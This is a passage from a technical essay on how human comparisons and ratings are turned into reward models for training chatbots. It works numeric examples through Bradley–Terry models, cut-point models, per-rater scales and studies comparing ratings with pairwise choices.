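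Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that act in a series of steps. Choices between gambles over whole courses of action determine the total reward of each course, except for the choice of zero and unit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also traces some failures of learning from comparisons to the lack of gambles. Attitudes to risk, which were a reason to doubt that gambles measure strength of preference, are less of a problem here because a deployed model receives an unpredictable mixture of prompts. A developer whose choices between gambles are consistent wants the highest average of the utilities that those choices reveal.

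*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes a simpler comparison, between answers to different prompts. It argues that such pairs tend to differ more in quality, so labellers will make fewer mistakes. But these comparisons only show which answer is better, while averaging depends on how large the differences are. Sometimes a ranking does reveal which difference is larger. If a labeller ranks the correct medical answer first, the two versions of a poem second and third, and the dangerous medical answer last, then the gap between the medical answers must be larger than the gap between the poems. If the medical answers come first and third and the poems second and fourth, either gap could be larger. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a good poem to be better than a good diagnosis. It is clearer and more useful to ask whether the improvement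 in the poem or in the diagnosis matters more.

### What comparisons lose when people disagree

A chatbot serves many people, who want different things. Even if a developer cares only about users' average satisfaction, comparisons may not contain enough information to maximise it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying the difference in utility by a number β, which is larger when choices are more consistent. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

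The following population, a version of their example with β = 5, shows why no method is perfect. One answer, X, competes with many others.

| | Share of users | Utility of X | Utility of any other answer | Chance of picking X over another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| **Everyone** | 100% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 50% |

X has about two and a half times the average utility of any other answer, but every answer, including X, wins exactly half its comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can identify X from them. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of picking X only four times as far from 50%, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as it approaches certainty.

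Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and grows roughly in proportion to β. The loss is meaningful only if one user's 1 really is ten times another user's 0.1, so the theorem takes for granted the comparability between people that Sen showed to be necessary.

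RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. When people disagree, it ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, which amounts to a Borda count. An answer's score then depends on which other answers it was compared with. Another of their examples, again with numbers for β = 5, has three answers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
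| **Average** | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involving A or B set them against C. A wins 3.2% of the time and B wins 3.6%, because B has a few keen supporters, so the reward model scores B above A. This would do no harm if the language model could learn to give answer C. But if the original model almost never writes C, and training has to keep the model close to the original, then training mostly shifts the model from A towards B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. Losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β.

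An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in direct comparisons. Users would choose A over B about 71% of the time, so Nash learning would favour A. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. These results cover worst cases and don't show how much average utility is lost in practice. The problem also arises outside training, since the Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model to choices by very different users.

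### Why it matters who gave which label

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use an example about summaries to show how training can favour an answer that few people want. Three equally common types of user assign these rewards.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
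| **Average** | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries have a higher average than the medium one, but by the Bradley–Terry formula the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of them, so DPO favours it. Types 1 and 3 both slightly prefer medium to short, and together they outweigh type 2's much stronger preference for short.

Shirali and colleagues also used 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys to see how much such rankings depend on which responses the labellers compare. They estimated the rewards that different political groups attach to the possible responses. Even with everyone's preferences unchanged, varying how often each response appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 of the questions and the top response for 136. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumed unlimited comparisons.

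The main negative result is that anonymous comparisons aren't always enough to tell even which of two answers has the higher average reward. Suppose 75% of labels favour answer X over answer Y. This could happen if everyone gives X a reward 1.1 points higher. It could also happen if 80% of people give X a reward 2.7 points higher and pick it about 94% of the time, while the other 20% give Y a reward 20 points higher and always pick Y. In the second case, Y has the higher average reward by about 1.8 points.

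Two labels from the same person help to distinguish these cases. If everyone is alike and mistakes are independent, a person asked twice would pick X both times 56% of the time. In the divided population, the figure is 70%. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people disagree, and correct DPO accordingly. The correction is only approximate, because it is hard to tell from repeated choices whether the minority's preference is 20 points strong or only 10.

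A dataset in which every type of user labels every pair would allow an exact answer. If types 1, 2 and 3 give X a lead of d₁, d₂ and d₃ points, then by the Bradley–Terry formula

chance that all pick X / chance that all pick Y = e^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

so the cases of unanimous agreement reveal the sum, and with it the average. In a test with three simulated types, who wanted long, short or medium-length text, learning from unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The method is wasteful, because it throws away every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of the same direct kind that finds the right answer must do this. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

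Adding up the types' scores still requires a common unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit is a person's own inconsistency. Someone with weak preferences who labels carefully will make the same choices as someone with strong preferences who labels carelessly. Gölz and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues both make people's units comparable by assuming that everyone is equally consistent, which can't be tested from their choices.

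*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time each choice takes to recover the missing information. In its model, a labeller gathers impressions of two answers until the evidence for one of them reaches a boundary. The evidence gets there sooner when the preference is stronger, so quick choices should count for more. In the divided population above, the 20% who strongly prefer Y would show it by choosing quickly. If the boundary is the same for everybody, choices and times together reveal the average preference, even when each anonymous labeller makes only one choice.

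Echenique and colleagues tested this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared each estimate with the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from choices and response times scored about 0.998, and estimates from choices alone scored about 0.993. *ResponseRank* (2025) also found that response times help to recover the sizes of differences, but that they help less when they are noisy. Response times may be very noisy for chatbot answers, which vary in length and take time to read.

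A shared boundary means that all labellers are equally cautious, so this method still relies on an assumption about comparability, though perhaps a more plausible one than before. It also works better for comparing people than for comparing prompts. A labeller may spot a spelling error in a second but need several minutes to find a wrong dose, so using speed would again make the spelling error look more important.

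## Ways to turn ratings into rewards

When raters score answers one at a time, developers don't have to infer how much better one answer is from how often or how quickly people choose it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, calls all such scores "cardinal feedback", even verbal ones such as "poor" and "good". That name describes the form of the scores, which act as amounts only if developers use them that way in training. This choice can change which answer the language model learns to give.

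Suppose five people rate two jokes by a chatbot from 1 to 5. Joke X is risky, and joke Y is bland.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

### Ratings as quantities

The simplest method treats each rating as a measurement with some error. Training looks for the reward r that minimises the sum of squared errors:

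(r − first rating)² + … + (r − last rating)²

Regression on ratings fits the reward r to the average rating. If X averages 3.4 and Y averages 3.6, Y's reward is higher by 0.2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trains one of its reward models this way, using helpfulness ratings.

This is score voting, and it needs the same assumptions, that the steps between ratings are equal and that a point is the same size for everyone. It needs further assumptions if different people rate different answers, as they often do, because a harsh marker who rates only X puts X at a disadvantage.

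The average also hides disagreement. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, its reward is 3, the same as if everyone had given it 3. If training minimised absolute errors instead of squared ones, the reward would be the median, which is 5 for X and 4 for Y, so X would win. Choosing between squared and absolute errors is therefore also a choice between score voting and the median rule.

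In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) object to the usual way of comparing text-writing systems, in which people rate a sample of each system's output and the system with the highest average rating wins. They treat a system as a lottery over texts, so its average rating estimates its expected utility. The averages then match a rater's preferences between systems only if those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and the rater's ratings are accurate utilities. They give four reasons to doubt that these requirements are met.

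Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's first objection is that the steps between ratings may be unequal. They cite a 2019 survey by Amidei and colleagues, in which 31 of 38 papers treated ratings as evenly spaced and only one justified doing so. They call equal spacing impossible to verify. That seems too strong, since the slider and height studies partly tested it, though not for ratings of text.

The second reason applies even if the steps are equal. Suppose texts have a true quality between 0 and 5, and a rater rounds it up to the next whole number. One system writes two texts of quality 2.9, and another writes one of 2.1 and one of 3.1. The first system is better on average, at 2.9 against 2.6. But its texts are both rated 3, while the other's are rated 3 and 4, so the second system has the higher average rating, at 3.5 against 3. Such a reversal happens when the true gap between the systems (here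 0.3) is smaller than the difference between their average rounding errors (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8).

Rounding can't reverse a gap of a full point, and a finer scale makes the problem smaller. If both systems' texts vary widely in quality, the rounding errors will average about half a point for each system and mostly cancel. The objection is therefore strongest when two similar systems are rated on a coarse scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that this is common, because most new systems are only slightly better than old ones.

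Their third reason is that disasters can lead people to violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which says that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. If a little offensive text makes a chatbot unusable, mixing it into the output of two chatbots makes both worthless, so someone who preferred one of them no longer does, even though the chatbots' averages would still differ.

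The fourth is that people use the same scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a 2003 proof by Boutilier that utilities can be averaged across people if they all agree on the best and worst outcomes and use the same two numbers for them. Showing translators a correct and an incorrect translation can fix the ends of the scale, but the same can't be done for stories, because no single story is the best possible one.

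For translation, they recommend continuous scales with both kinds of reference. A continuous scale removes rounding errors, but it doesn't ensure that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences to the person rating. For stories, they ask each person to read a fixed amount from two systems and estimate how likely they are to prefer one to the other. They tested this on versions of the language model GPT-3, expecting, among other things, that people would prefer larger versions to smaller ones. The probability estimates recovered all five expected preferences, while average ratings on a five-point scale recovered two. This is good evidence for the method if the expectations were right.

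Averaging can also waste information. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports Howcroft and Rieser's finding that statistical tests are less likely to detect real differences when they treat ordinal ratings as evenly spaced.

### Ratings as ordered categories

Another method uses only the order of the grades. It assumes that an answer has a hidden score r, and that each rater's impression of it is r plus a random error. The rater gives a 1 if the impression falls below a cut point c₁, a 2 if it falls between c₁ and c₂, and so on. Cut points are grading thresholds on the scale of r. If the errors follow a logistic curve, then

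P(rating at most k) = s(c_k − r)

where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose training on many other ratings has put the four cut points at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The model then expects these ratings:

| Hidden score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| r = 1 | 2% | 10% | 38% | 38% | 12% |
| r = 2 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |

The reward is the score that makes the actual ratings most likely. That score is about 2.3 for X and 1.2 for Y, so X is now ahead by 1.1. With squared errors, a rating has more influence on the reward the further it is from it. Here that influence has an upper limit, so the three 5s outweigh the two 1s, much as they do in a median.

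Raters don't need to use equal steps, because the cut points can have any spacing. Calling the top grade 50 instead of 5 would change nothing. But the rewards still have equal steps, and these now come from the assumed shape of the errors. The formula implies that

ln(share above k / share at or below k) = r − c_k

so one more point of reward always multiplies the odds of passing a cut point by about 2.7.

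Assuming a different error distribution would change the sizes of the steps. Suppose one revision of an answer raises the share of raters who give it at least a 4 from 50% to 90%, and a second revision raises it to 99%. If the errors are logistic, the first revision adds 2.2 points and the second adds 2.4. If the errors are normally distributed, the first adds 1.28 in that model's units and the second adds 1.04, so the first improvement is now the larger one.

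With enough grades, we may be able to tell which of these two shapes fits the data better, but not whether the errors are the same size all along the scale. If we replace every score r with e^r and let the errors grow in proportion to the score, the model predicts exactly the same ratings. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step becomes 2.7 times as large as the first. Bond and Lang applied the same transformation to happiness.

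Unlike comparisons within a prompt, cut points can show that one improvement is larger than another when raters are unanimous about both. If everyone raises an answer from 3 to 4 when someone corrects its spelling, its reward rises from 0 to 2. If everyone raises a medical answer from 2 to 4 when someone corrects the dose, its reward rises from −2 to 2, which is twice the increase. This works only if raters apply the same standards to every prompt. If they grade each answer against others to the same prompt, a 4 for a poem and a 4 for a diagnosis are hardly comparable.

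The jokes fit this model badly. With a score of 2.3, X should get a 1 from about one rater in 200, but two in five gave it a 1. The raters seem to disagree about the joke itself rather than make random errors about a single level of quality. The model can't represent this disagreement. With these cut points, it gives a reward of 0 both to an answer that everyone rates 3 and to one that half the raters rate 1 and half rate 5.

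*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore predicts a probability for every rating instead of a single score. It can represent X as having a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1. It learns from comparisons by calculating the chance that one answer's rating exceeds the other's:

P(X beats Y) = sum over k of P(X gets k) × P(Y gets less than k)

This comes to 60% for the jokes if the predicted ratings match the table. But training on comparisons alone pushes the preferred answer's probabilities towards the top grade and the other answer's towards the bottom, so it may not preserve a real split. The method can use extra labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to keep probabilities within the right part of the scale. Training the chatbot still requires one number per answer, and if the developer uses the average of the predicted ratings, that number hides the split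 again.

Methods outside language modelling also use ordered grades. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sorts examples of an agent's behaviour by predicted reward and sets the boundaries between grades so that each grade covers the same share of examples as in the person's ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trains on errors in rank instead of errors in the ratings.

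### Ratings reduced to comparisons

A developer who trusts only the order of each rater's scores can record which joke each person rated higher and discard the numbers. X wins three of the five comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives

r(X) − r(Y) = ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41

so X leads. This reading doesn't require people to have matching scales. Raters could stretch, shift or bend their ratings in different ways without changing the result, as long as each of them rated both jokes.

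One drawback is that rater 1's one-point preference for X counts as much as rater 4's two-point preference for Y. The labels also omit the level of both ratings and, usually, ties. A pair rated 2 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 5 and 4, so the reward model can't learn that both answers in the first pair are poor. Another drawback is that the size of the reward now depends on how often people make each choice.

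Developers sometimes discard this kind of information even after paying to collect it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of Llama 3 asked people to rate the preferred answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". The developers then merged the first two groups and discarded the other two.

The loss may be small for some purposes. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset of choices, scores and written comments, and found that scores added only modest information about the overall preference once the choices were known. But the overall preference is a comparison, so choices were bound to predict it well. The result doesn't show that scores add little information about how much an improvement matters.

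Ratings and comparisons can also be combined to estimate a single scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats a thumbs-up as a comparison between an item and a hidden standard, so both kinds of label depend on the same underlying values, though they can differ in accuracy. As with comparisons alone, larger values and more accurate labelling have the same effect on the labels, so the unit is still arbitrary.

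### Comparisons with a stated meaning

Raters can also compare two answers directly and say how much better one is. Suppose raters 1 to 3 call X "slightly better" and raters 4 and 5 call Y "better". Training requires a number for each phrase. Liu and colleagues suggest giving that number in the instructions, for example by defining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer that answer. On a five-step scale from "X is better" to "Y is better", the labels are then worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for X. Three raters gave X 0.75 and two gave it 0, so its average is 0.45.

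If Z is the value of a label and d is X's lead in reward, training minimises the average of

−Z × ln s(d) − (1 − Z) × ln s(−d)

The best d makes s(d) equal the average label. That average is 0.45 here, so d = ln(0.45 / 0.55), or about −0.20. Y therefore leads, whereas X led with plain choices. The winner depends on the percentage assigned to "slightly better". If it stood for more than 83% of people instead of 75%, X would lead here as well.

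The method requires the labels for every pair of answers to average to the true share of people who prefer the first answer, a condition Liu and colleagues call marginal unbiasedness. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first answer and raters can label it "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0), the condition holds when 60% of raters say "better" and 40% say "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Individual raters can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues compare this to Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

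Under this condition, every set of labels leads to the same rewards with unlimited data. With limited data, graded labels have an advantage because they vary less around the true share. When that share is 80%, plain choices have a variance of 0.16. If raters use only the two nearest labels, the variance is 0.06 with three labels and 0.01 with five. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that graded labels never give a reward model more opportunity to fit noise than plain choices do, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

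But their condition is easy to break. Suppose 60% of people prefer X, but everyone cautiously calls their own favourite only "slightly better". The labels average 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, and X's lead in reward is 0.20 instead of 0.41. To avoid this, raters have to set aside their own preference and estimate how many people share it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models, but a computer generated the labels from another reward model's scores in a way that guaranteed the condition. The experiments also set "slightly better" at 80%, not 75%.

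The resulting numbers have a clear meaning, but they measure how many people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake would therefore get a stronger label than correcting a wrong dose that many people miss.

### Learning what the grades mean

*Beyond Binary Preferences* learns from the data what range of reward differences each grade covers. It applies the cut-point formula to graded comparisons, using the difference between two answers' rewards instead of a single answer's score. The datasets it uses, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, have seven grades from −3 ("significantly worse") to 3 ("significantly better"), so the model learns six cut points.

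Earlier methods assigned numbers to the grades by hand. Llama 2's developers tried requiring the preferred answer's score to lead by an extra 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade. Another method counted strong preferences two or three times as much as weak ones, and a third treated the grades as probabilities, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. The paper objects that none of these methods includes an account of how people choose a grade.

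Assuming symmetry simplifies the paper's own model. If people are as ready to call X "slightly better" than Y as they are to call Y "slightly worse" than X, and likewise for the other grades, the cut points must mirror each other around zero. In the paper's tests, the model usually did better with this restriction than without it. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. The grades evidently contain information about strength that the model can learn, but its predictions are far from precise.

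The cut points also adjust for errors that all raters share. When the experimenters shifted some or even all of the labels by one grade, the model's accuracy at picking the better answer hardly changed. We should expect this from a method that uses only the order of the grades. The result doesn't show that the method can handle raters who each shift their labels differently.

Learning the cut points makes it hard to fix the unit of reward. The paper proves that if the model places every training example in the right grade, multiplying all its rewards and cut points by any number above 1 improves the measured fit. To stop the numbers from growing without limit, the method adds a penalty for large cut points. The unit of reward therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of penalty. This doesn't affect comparisons of average rewards, because the same unit applies to every prompt, but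 it does affect how strongly the reward pulls the chatbot away from its original behaviour.

### A separate scale for each rater

All of these methods can treat raters as interchangeable. To allow for differences in scale use, Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives each rater a straight line:

rating = a × r + b + error

Here r is a shared reward model's score, a is the rater's stretch and b is their shift. A line based on a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each person's a and b towards the average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

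τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the uncertainty of that person's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the person's own estimate gets a weight of 25%. If more ratings reduce V to 1, it gets 80%.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. With one line for all 1,394 people, the typical error in predicting their other scores was 25.5 points. A separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and moving those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences in how people used the scale, so developers couldn't correct for those differences by demographic group.

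The correction left the accuracy of predicted comparisons unchanged at 68.34%, because applying a line that slopes upwards never changes the order of two answers. Some of the improvement came only from learning how high each person tends to rate, so it remained even when the rewards contained no information. On coherence scores from another dataset, the method made predictions worse for two of three Llama models.

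The formula assumes that everyone shares one ranking and differs only in how they report it. Raters 4 and 5 break this assumption because they prefer Y to X, while the others prefer X to Y. If the shared reward puts X higher, fitting their ratings would require a downward slope. If they also gave a few ratings that agreed with the others, their slope might come out nearly flat instead, and their disagreement would look like a habit of using only part of the scale.

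Rasch models, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, combine differences between raters with ordered categories. In Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), *Rating the Raters*, the odds of a rating of k against a rating of k − 1 follow

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − τ_k

where τ_k is a threshold for moving up to grade k. (The "quality" in their study was how hateful a social media comment was.) *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of model to human and AI ratings of summaries. Each rater has one number for severity, which makes high grades harder or easier to get, but everyone has the same spacing between thresholds.

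These models can show when a rating scale isn't working. The thresholds should rise from one grade to the next. If they don't, at least one grade isn't the most likely answer at any level of quality. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about each comment. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds had no clear order, even though the language models agreed closely with one another about violence. So agreement between raters isn't enough to show that the grades measure what they should.

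The same study also found that a scale built from AI ratings ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. But the AI scale put the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart. A developer who replaced human raters with AI ones might therefore keep most of the ranking but change the size of the rewards.

A more flexible model gives each rater their own cut points, as *Intelligent Hybrid Man-Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2013) did for people rating translations. This allows for any pattern of harsh and lenient grading, but it needs many ratings from each person. If we assume nothing about the cut points, Morreau's theorem applies again.

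An assumption about how cut points vary between users can supply the missing cardinal information. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), each user gives a thumbs-up to every item whose score exceeds a private threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an item with a score of 0.7 gets a thumbs-up from 70% of users. Equal differences in score then produce equal differences in the share of approvals, even though each user reports only yes or no. This result depends on the assumed spread of thresholds, whereas the cut-point model depends on the assumed shape of the errors.

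### What each calculation assumes

A developer can test many of these assumptions before relying on them.

| Operation | Assumption needed | Way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Record which answer a rater scored higher | The same person rated both, and their order is stable | Repeat some pairs later, in the opposite order, and count the reversals |
| Average one person's ratings over several prompts | Equal steps, and the same standards for every prompt | Recalculate with mildly uneven steps; mix prompts and see whether ratings change |
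| Average different people's ratings | Equal steps and points of equal size; also equal severity if people rate different answers | Have everyone rate some of the same answers, and compare the spread and level of their ratings |
| Take the median rating | Shared grading thresholds | Have everyone grade the same reference answers |
| Fit a hidden score with cut points | Errors of the same shape and size for every answer, and shared cut points | Compare predicted and actual shares of each grade; try another error curve. Constant error size can't be fully tested |
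| Turn the share of wins into a difference in reward | Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula | If X beats Y 75% of the time and Y beats Z 75% of the time, X should beat Z 90% of the time |
| Treat "slightly better" as 75% | Labels average out to the true share of people | Ask a large, representative group for plain choices on the same pairs |
| Give each rater a stretch and a shift | One shared order of merit | Predict ratings left out of the fit, and look for flat or downward slopes |
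| Compare a gain on one prompt with a gain on another | A common unit across prompts | Ask raters which of the two improvements matters more, and by how much |

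## What happens when ratings are used in training

Most developers now train chatbots on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as common practice and notes that ratings often serve only as background data. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual reason, that people often compare answers more easily and reliably than they score them. Experiments support this for some tasks but not for others.

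### Questions with a right answer

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) set seven tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, each for 100 people. They assigned people at random either to score items one by one or to compare them in pairs. In one task, some people estimated how much of a box each circle filled, while others said which of two circles filled more. To count errors the same way for both groups, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a person had scored higher.

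| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| People's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of misspelt words | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their figures show how often people disagreed with one another. Comparing produced fewer errors in every task. It was also faster, taking less than a third of the time for distances and spelling.

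The city distances suggest that comparisons may be more informative than scores. People's estimates in miles put the cities in an order that was hardly better than guesswork, yet people who only had to pick the longer distance were right five times out of six. Anyone can turn scores into an order, but that would make scores at least as informative as comparisons only if people compared two things by first scoring each of them.

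A score can still show how far apart two items are, which a single comparison can't. Shah and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the true quantities, using the answers of five randomly chosen people from each group and repeating the draw 100 times. For city distances, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.17 against 0.33). For misspelt words, where the two kinds of label were similarly noisy, scores had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between draws. Before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled all the estimates so that the highest and lowest matched the true ones. This helped the comparisons by supplying a zero and a unit, which they can't provide.

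Their theorem explains what the choice depends on. With n labels spread evenly over d items, the expected squared error per item from scoring is

d × (noise of a score)² / n

The error from comparing has the same form, but with the noise of a comparison instead of the noise of a score, and a different multiplier. The multiplier depends on how widely the items vary relative to the noise, because if everybody picks the same item, more comparisons add little information about the size of the gap. It doesn't depend on n or d, so collecting more labels makes both methods more accurate without changing which is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) repeats this conclusion.

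However, the theorem only puts the multiplier between two bounds, so it doesn't show where one method overtakes the other. If the items' values lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the upper bound is hundreds of millions of times the lower one. More usefully, the researchers recommend trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise.

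### Learning from 800 translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared training on ratings with training on pairwise choices. The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between the two translations of each sentence. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each model to improve a translation system.

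| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Same, after standardising each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement of people with themselves on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with a standard measure of quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Translation score (BLEU) after training, from 27.0 | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Ratings were about as reliable as comparisons, and they led to a better reward model and a slightly better translator. People agreed with themselves more often when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few participants. The improvement from standardising the ratings suggests that raters disagreed partly because they used the scale differently.

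Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to the reliability of standardised ratings, but one of their own checks suggests another cause. They repeated the training with labels calculated automatically from reference translations, which removed human error, and ratings still gave better results by a similar margin (28.2 against 27.8). Ratings may have contained more information per label or suited the training method better. Because there were so few human labels, both reward models were also trained on about 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, so the results might not carry over to a reward model trained only on human labels.

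### When the two kinds of label disagree

There is rarely a reference answer to check a chatbot's answer against, so researchers often compare ratings with choices between pairs of answers. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of label from people and from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Both rated a small language model's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same answers, with the option to call them equal.

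| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison match | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two kinds of label disagree in about 60% of cases. This figure can make the conflict seem larger than it is, because in most of these cases one label is a tie and the other is not. Two answers can both deserve a 5 even if a reader slightly prefers one of them. Opposite preferences are much rarer, but they make up about a third of the human-labeled cases in which neither label is a tie.

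People also disagree with one another when they all give the same kind of label. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point if only one side called a tie. Counted the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree about 63% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, because only the first uses a majority, but they suggest that changing the kind of label may cause little more disagreement than changing the person.

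Bansal and colleagues found some differences in what people paid attention to. In one case, people who compared two answers chose the denser one and called the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. In another case, the raters rewarded density, and the people who compared answers cared more about accuracy. So there is no clear sign that either format consistently favours dense answers.

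Such cases show why we can't tell from a disagreement which label is wrong. Someone rating a single answer may check it against the instructions. Someone comparing two answers notices how they differ, and may give that difference more weight than it would have had in a rating. Both people can answer their own question correctly, just as French voters could sincerely say that Bayrou would make a good president without wanting him to win.

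We can show that one label is mistaken only by checking both against an independent measure, such as the true distances in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, which label to use depends on the purpose. A chatbot's user normally sees one answer, so a rating may better reflect whether that answer is good enough. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot is more directly interested in which one people prefer.

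The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected Bansal and colleagues' assessment of the finished systems. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate, compared with picking an answer at random.

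| | People judge by comparing | People judge by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each way of judging favours the system trained with the same kind of label. The advantage of comparisons in the first column supports this, but ratings lead by only 0.7 points in the second, a gap that chance could easily produce with 553 instructions. The reward model trained on comparisons also had nearly twice as many labels, at four times the cost.

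### Both labels from the same raters

Nvidia's researchers made a closer comparison by collecting both kinds of label from the same people. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, raters scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* says the 7,118 resulting pairs allow the first fair test of the two methods, because earlier datasets used different answers for each method.

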